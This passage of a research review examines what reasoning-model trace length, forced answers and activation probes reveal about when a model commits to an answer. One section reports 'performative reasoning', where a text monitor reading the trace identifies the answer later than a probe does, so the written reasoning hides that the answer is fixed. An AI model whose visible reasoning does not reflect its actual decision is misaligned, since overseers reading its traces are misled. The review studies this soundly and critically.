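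They then trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 of these traces, all from mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm. On new mazes generated the same way, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its trace lengths roughly followed those of A*. This relationship disappeared on mazes from a structurally different generator. On grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

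Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how complex it is. For example, the empty grids, which are the easiest problems for a person, led to some of the longest traces.

The evidence has weaknesses, however. The main results are scatter plots without correlation coefficients, and Palod and colleagues partly judge correlation by whether the model's traces were as long as those of A*. That test is too strict, because a model that always wrote twice as much as A* would fail it even though its trace lengths would track difficulty perfectly. The model they tested also had no broad pretraining or reinforcement learning, so it may have handled unfamiliar problems much worse than a large reasoning model would.

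The experiment shows that a link between trace length and difficulty on one set of problems may not hold on another. A researcher who wants to use length to measure difficulty should first check it on problems of the same kind whose difficulty is known.

### Length as a warning of error

A model might also write more because it is unsure. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten sets of questions with six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time. For OpenThinker2-32B, it happened 72.8% of the time on average, with results for individual sets ranging from 61.6% to 81.0%.

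Trace length was about as informative as asking the model how confident it was, and adding the two measures together usually worked better than either alone. Length was much less informative in the models without reasoning training. It was also less reliable on questions that the models usually got wrong.

As with hedging, harder questions might explain both the longer traces and the errors. Devic and colleagues therefore divided 10,000 mathematics questions into levels of difficulty, and longer traces were still more likely to be wrong within each level. This makes difficulty less likely to be the whole explanation, but GPT-4o rated the difficulty, and questions within a level can still differ in how hard they are for a particular model. A stricter test would compare several attempts at the same question, as Nyandwi and colleagues did for expressions of doubt.

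The training method might also create the link. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, divides each answer's credit by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a version that omits this division. The measure rose from 55.8% before training to 58.5% with ordinary GRPO and 59.1% with the altered version. The division is therefore not necessary for the effect, but both gains are small, and a single set of trivia questions accounts for nearly half of the gain with the altered version.

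OpenThinker2 had much better results after learning from example traces. Its developers used trace length to select difficult training questions, and Devic and colleagues say this partly explains why length works so well for this model. This fits Vankov and colleagues' suggestion that models learn how much to write from their training data.

Length also overlaps heavily with hedging, so a long trace full of hedges provides roughly one warning rather than two. Devic and colleagues identified the words at which a model was least certain what to write next, which included "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". The number of these words in a trace closely tracked its length. Counting just one of them, often "maybe", gave an average of 72.4%, though this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best word for each set of questions after seeing which answers were right.

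### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Results like these depend on what a study compares. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and ten at a hard one, with these invented results:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problem | 8 traces of 600 tokens | 2 traces of 400 tokens |
| Hard problem | 2 traces of 1,500 tokens | 8 traces of 1,000 tokens |
| Average over both | 780 tokens | 880 tokens |

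Overall, wrong answers have longer traces, but on each problem, right answers have traces 1.5 times as long as wrong ones. The overall pattern is reversed because most wrong answers come from the hard problem, where all the traces are long. The bottom row alone could mislead a reader into concluding that this model should write less.

Cohen's d is a standard way to express a difference between two groups. Wang uses this version:

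d = (mean log length of wrong answers − mean log length of right answers) / (pooled standard deviation)

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within the two groups, so a d of 1 means the groups' averages are one pooled standard deviation apart. Taking logarithms makes a doubling in length count the same for short and long traces. In the invented data, d is +0.37, but like the bottom row of the table, this figure mixes differences between problems with differences between attempts.

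Item fixed effects separate the two. This method gives every problem its own baseline length and compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem. In a simple form, the equation is

log(length) = baseline for the problem + β × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + error.

For the invented data, β is log(1.5), or about +0.41, so right answers have longer traces once the problem is held constant.

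Wang applied both methods to data from de Varda and colleagues and the human studies they drew on. The main task was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. Models tended to produce longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. However, people and models differed in which attempts were long.

| Task | d for people | d for models | Item-controlled difference |
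| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-ARC (visual puzzles) | −0.10 | 1.47 to 3.13 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT (intuitive reasoning) | +0.07 | 0.59 to 1.42 | −0.41 |
| Cortes (relational reasoning) | −0.31 | 0.82 to 1.96 | −0.97 |

The H-ARC range covers the four models with enough data. The last column gives the difference between models and people in how being right affects log duration, using the same baseline for each problem. On H-ARC, −0.66 means that the ratio of successful to failed durations was about half as large for models as for people. When Wang analyzed the two groups separately, people's successful attempts at a puzzle lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were about 24% shorter.

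When people attempted H-ARC, success within a puzzle was associated with more time (a slope of +0.24 in log units), but across puzzles, those solved more often took less time (−0.54). These opposite trends nearly cancel, which is why d is close to zero.

The models' results are harder to interpret because the data contain only one attempt per model and problem. Comparisons within a puzzle are therefore between different models and can't show that a given model writes more when it fails. Successes were also rare. QwQ-32B failed 380 of the 400 puzzles, so its d depends on 20 successful traces.

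The Cortes results are even less secure because each model made only five to eight errors. All the d values are positive, but when Wang analyzed the models separately with item fixed effects, right answers had longer traces. Analyzing models and people together reversed the direction again. A claim that models "overthink" such problems would therefore depend on the choice of analysis.

Wang attributes the H-ARC difference to how people and models decide when to stop. On this account, another step is worth taking if the expected improvement in the answer justifies the extra time or computation. People seem to follow something like this rule. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) found that players in more than 12 million online games spent longer on positions where extra computation was more beneficial.

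On H-ARC, some people failed quickly after changing only a few squares, which suggests that they gave up, while others worked for a long time and still failed. The models seem less likely to stop early, so the length of a trace can reflect a model's tendency to continue as much as the quality of its work. A long search can still be worthwhile even if it finds nothing.

Wang also found 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters in failed H-ARC traces than in successful ones, after controlling for length, model and puzzle. The list of hedges included "wait", "actually" and "hmm", so the difference may come more from markers of reconsideration than from words such as "perhaps". On Cortes, hedging did not clearly differ between failed and successful traces, but failed traces were more repetitive.

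A long trace can contain serious-looking re-checks, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's often did in the moral dilemmas, or just repetition. Its length also includes everything the model writes after its answer is fixed. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes research by Weiyan Shi and colleagues in which 30% to 60% of the steps in reasoning models' mathematics traces had little causal effect on the answer.

### The deep-thinking ratio

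Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure effort per token instead of counting tokens. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and its prediction of the next token changes from layer to layer. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose that a prediction required more work if it was still changing in the late layers. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens whose predictions change this late. They calculate it in five steps.

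1. For each token, take the model's internal state after every layer and convert it into probabilities for the next token, using the conversion that the model normally applies after its last layer.
2. Measure how far each layer's probabilities are from the last layer's. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and, in bits, 1 for probabilities with no overlap.
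3. Find the first layer at which this distance is 0.5 or less. That is where the prediction settles.
4. Count the token as deep-thinking if its prediction settles in the last part of the stack, starting 85% of the way through.
5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the total number of tokens.

In a model with 36 layers, the 85% cut-off falls at layer 30.6, which rounds up to 31. If 180 of the 1,000 tokens in a trace settle at layer 31 or later, the ratio is 0.18. In an example from Chen and colleagues, words like "and" and "is" mostly settled early, while the numbers that followed an equals sign settled late. They describe a lower cut-off as stricter, but by their definition it would include more layers and count more tokens.

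They tested the deep-thinking ratio with eight model versions on three mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each combination of model version and test, they sorted the answers into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with the groups' accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only 2 of 32 combinations. The correlation between trace length and accuracy averaged −0.594.

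The relationship with length also changed with the effort setting, as these correlations for gpt-oss-120b show:

| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | −0.17 | −0.68 | −0.76 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.50 | −0.37 | −0.96 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.87 | −0.79 | −0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.68 | −0.34 | −0.97 |

Longer traces were more accurate on three of the four tests at low effort, but less accurate on all four at high effort. A long trace can therefore indicate either higher or lower accuracy in the same model, depending on the effort level. The deep-thinking ratio correlated positively with accuracy in all 12 of these cases.

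Correlations based on five group averages look much stronger than the relationship for individual answers. The groups also combined answers to different questions, so the ratio could partly reflect question difficulty, as in the invented table above.

A second experiment avoids that problem by choosing among answers to the same question. The researchers generated 48 answers to each question, kept half of them and took a majority vote. Keeping the shortest half gave higher accuracy than keeping the longest half in all eight combinations of two models and four tests, by 0.1 to 10.6 percentage points.

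Keeping the half with the highest deep-thinking ratios usually worked even better. With gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, this method scored 94.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 87.3% for the shortest half. A vote among all 48 answers scored 92.7%, but another table in the paper gives 90.0% for what appears to be the same vote, so it is uncertain how much the method improves on ordinary voting. It used only about half as many tokens as the full vote, because it calculated each answer's ratio from the first 50 tokens and stopped generating the lower-ranked half there.

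On AIME 2025, the ratio was as useful for choosing answers when computed from the first 50 tokens as from the whole trace. A model has barely started on a competition problem by then, so the ratio can't be detecting a check that takes place thousands of tokens later. It may reflect how well the attempt begins. The ratio is a promising way to select answers, but a prediction that settles late concerns only the next token and doesn't show that the model was still choosing between final answers.

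### Stopping traces at the same token limit

Wang proposes testing whether more reasoning helps by randomly assigning attempts at the same problem to different token limits and measuring how accuracy changes. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) ran a similar experiment. They stopped traces at fixed limits and used forced answering to get the model's answer at that point. If a trace had already ended, they normally used its actual answer.

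On 500 academic questions from MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B was right 50.4% of the time without reasoning. Accuracy rose to 60.0% with reasoning limited to 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048, 76.6% with 8,192 and 76.8% with complete traces. Reasoning helped considerably on these questions, unlike on most of the tasks Vankov and colleagues tested, but almost all the benefit came within the first 8,192 tokens.

The content of the trace mattered as well as its length. When Carlon and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with equally long reasoning about another question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points.

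The same method can show whether a model that writes less is reasoning more efficiently. A short trace could mean that the model reached a good answer sooner, or just that it stopped sooner. Carlon and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs on the same question at the same limit and sorted the pairs by whether each run had finished. Each group's contribution to the overall difference in accuracy is its share of the pairs multiplied by the difference in accuracy within it.

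In a hypothetical comparison, 100 pairs of low-effort and high-effort runs are scored at 512 tokens. Low effort leads by 11 percentage points overall, but 10 of those points come from the 40 pairs in which only the low-effort run has finished, where its accuracy is 25 points higher. The remaining point comes from the 50 pairs in which neither run has finished, where low effort leads by 2 points. In the other 10 pairs, both runs have finished and are equally accurate.

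The real results for gpt-oss were similar. At 512 tokens, low or medium effort was between 2.8 and 19.0 points more accurate than high effort. Pairs where only the lower-effort run had finished contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points of this gap, while pairs where both were still running contributed between −1.0 and 3.2. Most of the advantage therefore came from finishing sooner, and there was little sign that the lower-effort runs' unfinished reasoning was better. High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to finish.

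For Qwen3-14B, stating a token limit in the prompt and asking for concise reasoning shortened traces by 12% to 17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same limit. The size of the stated limit had little effect on trace length. When it rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA Diamond grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

A different instruction, to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, did raise accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens, from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from runs finishing sooner, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher in pairs where neither run had finished. That suggests a real change in the reasoning, though the plausible range for this difference is 0.6 to 5.0 points. By 2,048 tokens, there was no clear benefit.

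Comparisons between unfinished traces need care because the longest traces are not typical. At 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA Diamond were unfinished, so accuracy among them reflects a small and probably difficult set of questions. Carlon and colleagues therefore report how many traces remain unfinished at each token limit and include the finished ones in their main comparison.

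Stopping early also affected how much probability the models gave to the right answer. gpt-oss gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 20.9% to 36.0% of completed lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of high-effort traces stopped at the same length. Lower-effort runs produced more right answers by that point, but when they were wrong, they often gave the right answer almost no probability.

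## Finding the point at which the answer is fixed

Carlon and colleagues stopped traces at fixed token limits to see how accurate the models were by then. Stopping a single trace at many points shows when the model reached its final answer and whether it had a different one before, which directly tests whether the answer was still open at each point. Models often reach their final answer well before they stop writing, especially on questions that are easy for them. The exact point is less certain than the published percentages suggest, because it depends on the rule for calling an answer fixed, and because a model forced to answer early may not give the answer it would have reached by continuing.

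### Forced answering

According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), Lanham et al. introduced early answering to measure how much a model's stated reasoning matters. To use it, a researcher needs the question, a complete trace and a way to make the model continue from supplied text.

1. Let the model finish its trace, and record the final answer.
2. Divide the trace into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs.
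3. Give the model the question and the first *i* steps, close the reasoning section, and add the opening of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. Record the answer and its probability.
5. Repeat for every *i*, including *i* = 0, where the model has no reasoning to go on.

The output is a list of answers, one for each cut. A trace of 200 sentences takes 201 runs, but each run produces only a few tokens. Cutting less often takes fewer runs but is less precise. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a version with a cut every 2,048 tokens, which can place the fixed point up to 2,048 tokens too late.

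We still need a rule for deciding from the list when the answer became fixed. Suppose a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question is D, which is correct, and its forced answers are as follows.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced answer | C | D | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D |

Published rules put the fixed point in four different places. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first correct forced answer, which here comes after sentence 1, although the model then returns to C twice. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the last change of answer, which makes the answer fixed from sentence 6. Its smoothed version counts a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of sentences. If that number is two, the fixed point is sentence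 7. *VERS* (2026) requires four identical answers in a row, which happens at sentence 9.

The last-change rule is the best fit for studying deliberation, because it ignores early answers that the model later dropped and doesn't depend on the final answer being right. But it requires the whole trace, so we can't use it during generation to determine whether the current answer will last.

### How often the answer changes

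Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence for several Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed, smoothed | Changes per trace | Changes per trace, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
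| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

They summarize this by saying that the answer changed in only 32% of cases. Weighting the table's results by the number of examples gives 37% without smoothing and 31% with it, so the 32% figure evidently refers to smoothed answers. That figure also averages over very different tasks. Without smoothing, the answer changed in about 2% of traces when the model chose a tool and in 81% when it solved mathematics problems. The claim that models decide early therefore fits tool choice much better than mathematics.

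Another headline figure is that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change of answer. This too matches the smoothed results. It also seems to leave out traces in which the answer never changed, since including them would raise the share of tokens written after the answer was fixed, to nearly 100% in the tool task instead of the reported 57%.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared forced and reasoned answers from Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict world events. They forced answers only at the start, before any reasoning. These forced answers matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions in the main test and on 64% and 56% in two other tests. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by 1.9 percentage points, while forced answering used 50 to 70 times less compute.

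Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because about a third of the answers changed and the forced answers often had several plausible alternatives. Reasoning also raised the probability of the leading candidate on two-thirds of questions. The 67% agreement rate is hard to judge without knowing how often two reasoned attempts at the same question agree. Forecasting may also be an unusual case, since reasoning cannot supply a missing news report.

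When a forced answer changes as the trace grows, the cause could be the content of the reasoning or merely the additional text. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), using five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and compared each partial trace with three substitutes of equal length.

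| Text supplied to the model | Change in accuracy compared with no trace |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 points |

Most of the gain therefore depends on a coherent argument about the right question, and little of it comes from length or the look of reasoning. Some of the gain remains after shuffling, perhaps because the shuffled text still contains key terms or the answer itself.

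### Whether forcing creates the answer

A model that has to give an answer halfway through a trace will usually give one, even if it would otherwise have kept several options open. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the text added to prompt this answer pushes the model to commit when it might have continued to deliberate.

One alternative is to cut the trace, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the original answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) ran 16 continuations from each of nine cuts. The median point at which 90% of continuations reached the original answer fell 40% to 80% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and problem size. Commitment built up over much of the trace, even without forced answers. But this method needs 144 continuations per trace and, like the reruns by Du and colleagues, measures how predictable the outcome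 is.

Forced answering and sampled continuations can disagree without either being wrong. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the chance that a model's answer would be right if it stopped now, which forced answering measures, from the chance that it would be right if it continued, which sampled continuations measure.

A forced answer that appears stable may not be the one the model would give if it were free to respond. *VERS* let a model think until four forced answers in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Returning that answer gave 39.5% accuracy. Closing the reasoning section and letting the model write its answer normally gave 49.4%, and letting it continue reasoning gave about 53%. Letting the model phrase its own answer closed most of the gap without adding tokens to the reasoning section.

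Some models also keep reasoning after the researcher closes the reasoning section. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models closed the section a second time, usually after more reasoning. Across five tests and two ways of choosing where to stop, this happened in 23% to 34% of QwQ-32B's answers but only 1% to 3% of Qwen3-14B's. A model distilled from R1 never did this when it had ended its own reasoning, but did it about 40% of the time when the early stop removed more than 90% of the trace. The risk of continued reasoning is therefore greatest near the start of a trace, which is also where the evidence for very early commitment comes from.

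Supplying the first words of an answer and allowing the model only a few more tokens leaves it little room for extra reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also excludes any forced answer in which the model resumes its calculation. According to *OS-Pruner* (2026), gpt-oss-20b consistently gives only a final answer when told to, so it needs less protection against extra reasoning.

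Formatting and token limits can distort the results as well. Ballon and colleagues found that 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained the notation for a boxed answer. This notation biased the model's forced answers towards option A and made accuracy fall over the last tenth of the trace. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 1,024 tokens made reasoning appear to reduce how often a model committed to wrong answers. Of the 35 reasoning runs without a committed answer, 31 had hit that limit, and the apparent benefit disappeared at a limit of 4,096.

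### Reading the answer with a probe

A probe avoids interrupting the model, because it works on the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token.

1. Collect many complete traces and save their activations.
2. Label each trace with the model's own final answer, right or wrong.
3. Train a small classifier to predict this label from traces cut at random points.
4. Run the classifier on new traces after every step.

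The probe outputs a probability for each possible answer at each step. Training it requires hundreds or thousands of traces, but using it afterwards takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. This kind of probe needs a fixed set of answers, such as A to D.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token before combining them. On easy questions, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the traces. A probe that read one token at a time had 31.9% accuracy, little better than chance, which was about 28%.

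A powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading one that the model had already formed. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. That control can't rule it out, because a probe that computed the answers itself would also fail to predict random labels. The probe's performance on harder questions is more informative. Without retraining, it predicted R1's answers to graduate-level science questions 67.8% of the time.

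In both models that Boppana and colleagues studied, probes could predict the final answer better than chance while the model was still processing the question. The model may have picked an option by then, or even a sound probe may be responding to wording that makes some options more likely. Forced answering helps separate these explanations. On the easy questions, R1's forced answers also matched its final answers at a high rate from the start, and when the two methods disagreed early on, the forced answer was right more often. The early signal in R1 is therefore not just a product of the probe.

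*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues that just before a model writes a candidate answer, its activations may indicate that candidate instead of the one it will finally choose. On two of the tests, the next candidate was a strong competitor to the final answer. On MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B, the final answer dominated, but the paper argues that even this doesn't show when the model committed. It recommends testing for both the next candidate and the final answer at the same position. A probe's accuracy can also depend on its training labels. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75% after the researchers corrected them.

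### Performative reasoning in R1 and GPT-OSS

Boppana and colleagues used the probe, forced answering and a text monitor to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial traces. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the answer the model seemed likely to give, or "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and the hard ones from GPQA Diamond.

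Reasoning counts as performative here if the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can. To measure this, the researchers compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose along the trace:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

They also calculated it with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
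| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On easy questions, the probe was accurate from the start, while the monitor started far behind and caught up quickly. The monitor's steep rise produces the high scores. On hard questions, the probe's and monitor's accuracy rose together for R1, which suggests that the answer formed as the model wrote. For GPT-OSS, the score fell only by about half on hard questions.

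The score measures a difference in slopes, so it doesn't detect a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. If the probe were right 90% of the time throughout and the monitor 40%, performativity would be zero, even though the text didn't reveal the answer in many traces. The monitor was also instructed to be cautious and avoid guessing early, which probably accounts for some of its delay. The score is best used to compare questions or models under the same monitor.

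Two of R1's traces illustrate the difference. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave one answer a probability above 90% from the first step. On a question about Python 3, the probe's probability reached 90% for the answer that would be correct in Python 2. At step 38, the model noted that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

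Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini label "inflection points", where the model backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered. They then separated R1's high-confidence traces on easy questions, in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These made up 215 of 522 traces.

| Inflection points per step | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
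| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Inflection points were about half as frequent in high-confidence traces. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 per step in high-confidence traces and 0.096 in the others. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that inflection points appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. But R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that roughly 15% of its inflection points fell in high-confidence traces. The other group could also include traces without large shifts, such as one in which the probe stayed at 70% throughout.

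Inflection points also did not reliably occur near a shift in the probe's prediction. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift of at least 20 points as in stretches without one, but only on easy questions. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations followed shifts more often on easy questions and less often on hard ones. The results also changed considerably with the window size and shift size, so they don't establish whether the text or the internal prediction changes first.

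### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues looked for a single sentence at which the answer becomes fixed. They used forced answering with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science problems. For the first *i* sentences of a trace, they define the step confidence as

p_i = the probability of the most likely first token of the forced answer.

(The printed formula has "arg max", which would return the token itself, but the paper uses *p_i* as a probability.) A threshold halfway between the confidence with no trace and with the full trace then separates three stages:

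τ = p_0 + ½ × (p_n − p_0)

- no guess, if the confidence is at or below τ
- mid-guess, if it is above τ but the forced answer differs from the final one
- final guess, if it is above τ and the forced answer matches the final one

The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence, p_i − p_(i−1). In the following invented trace, τ is 0.20 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
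| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced answer | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Confidence | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Stage | None | None | None | Mid | None | Final | Final | Final |

The largest rise, from 0.40 to 0.95, is at sentence 5, so the formula puts the boundary there. But if the confidence in 12 had reached 0.95 at sentence 3, the formula would have put the boundary at sentence 3, on an answer the model later dropped. A method in an appendix avoids this by tracking the probability of the final answer's first token instead. Anyone using the formula should check that the forced answer at the boundary matches the final one and doesn't change afterwards.

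In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which supports the idea of a sharp transition. On average, the boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also found that, across nine models, the most common mismatch between trace and answer was that the model kept writing after it had committed to an answer.

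Ballon and colleagues found that commitment rose steadily on average, but individual traces could still jump sharply. If ten traces each jump at a different tenth of their length, their average climbs smoothly. Not every trace has a sharp boundary, though. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used forced answering on models choosing their next action. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49% of the way through the trace. When the trace also stated a choice, the forced answer had settled a median of 523 tokens before that statement.

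Some mid-guesses may be only intermediate results, not rival answers that the model weighed. Scalena and colleagues give an example in which Gemma 4 was forced to answer partway through calculating 21 + 56 − 7 = 70 and gave 21. Mid-guesses still look like good evidence of weighing rival answers because, on MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with one were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens compared with 306), and separate attempts at a problem tended to share the same mid-guesses. Intermediate results would also recur from one attempt to the next, however.

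The researchers then tested whether the text on each side of the boundary affects the answer. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, they changed some of the numbers by up to 5 and forced the model to answer.

| Numbers altered | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

For changes before the boundary, the model received only the trace up to that point, but for changes after it, the model received the entire trace. Later sentences that restated the correct result could therefore protect the answer only in the second condition. A fairer test would keep the full trace in both conditions and alter the same number of figures on each side of the boundary.

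Changing a sentence that states the answer can also have an outsized effect. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), corrupting the last step, which contained the answer, cut a small model's accuracy from 82% to 29%, while corrupting the step before it made no measurable difference. This effect may explain why 28% of answers changed in Scalena and colleagues' experiment when half the later numbers were wrong. Those changes at least show that text after the boundary can influence a forced answer.

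Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer, but they caution against treating it as useless. It might adjust the model's confidence or support later turns in a conversation. A check that confirms the answer also leaves it unchanged, so the check can easily fall after the boundary even if a failed check would have led the model to reconsider. Establishing whether the model would have reconsidered requires testing the check itself.

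### "Wait" and "but" on both sides

Scalena and colleagues compared how often sentences opened with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" before and after the boundary. The rates were similar. For example, about 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after it. Only "let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary, and only in Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b.

This can be true even though Boppana and colleagues found that inflection points were rarer in high-confidence traces. Suppose that a model opens 2% of its sentences with "wait" on questions it finds easy and 6% on questions it finds hard, with each rate the same before and after the boundary. A trace with many uses of "wait" would probably come from a hard question, but a particular "wait" wouldn't show whether the answer was already fixed at that step. The mixed results on timing fit this explanation.

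The studies also measured different things. Scalena and colleagues counted opening words, whereas the second study instructed Gemini to label only genuine changes of course, so some of the words counted in the first study would not have qualified as inflection points in the second. The safer conclusion is that frequent reconsideration markers in a trace suggest the question was uncertain for that model, and that locating the uncertainty requires forced answers or a probe.

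### Task difficulty and model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on task difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that the position of the boundary depends mainly on the model family. The choice of traces explains at least part of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised the probability of the right answer by less than 0.5. These filters remove many of the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found the strongest performativity, so difficulty can make less difference in the traces that remain.

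The measures also differ. A model that repeats itself after reaching its answer will have an earlier boundary, as a percentage of the trace, than a model that stops there, even if both needed the same number of tokens to reach the answer. Performativity depends instead on how quickly a text monitor can also identify the answer.

Each study also has results that support the other's conclusion. On the hard questions, performativity was 0.012 for R1 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS, a large difference between models on the same test. In Scalena and colleagues' results, gpt-oss-20b's boundary moved by 25 points between tests, although it never came as early as Gemma 4's.

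Difficulty depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that on the easy questions, the probe could predict the full R1's answers early in the trace, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that models ignored altered reasoning on tasks that were easy for them and followed it on hard ones, and that reasoning training partly offset this pattern. So neither difficulty nor model family is enough on its own to predict when a model will commit to an answer.

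### Early exit

If the text after the fixed point doesn't affect the answer, a system could stop there and save the remaining tokens. This is called early exit. It also tests whether the fixed point was located correctly, since stopping too soon lowers accuracy.

| Study and model | Test | Accuracy retained | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 97% | 68% |
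| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 97% | 50% |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, fast exit | MATH-500 | 89% | 39% |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, cautious exit | MATH-500 | 98% | 26% |

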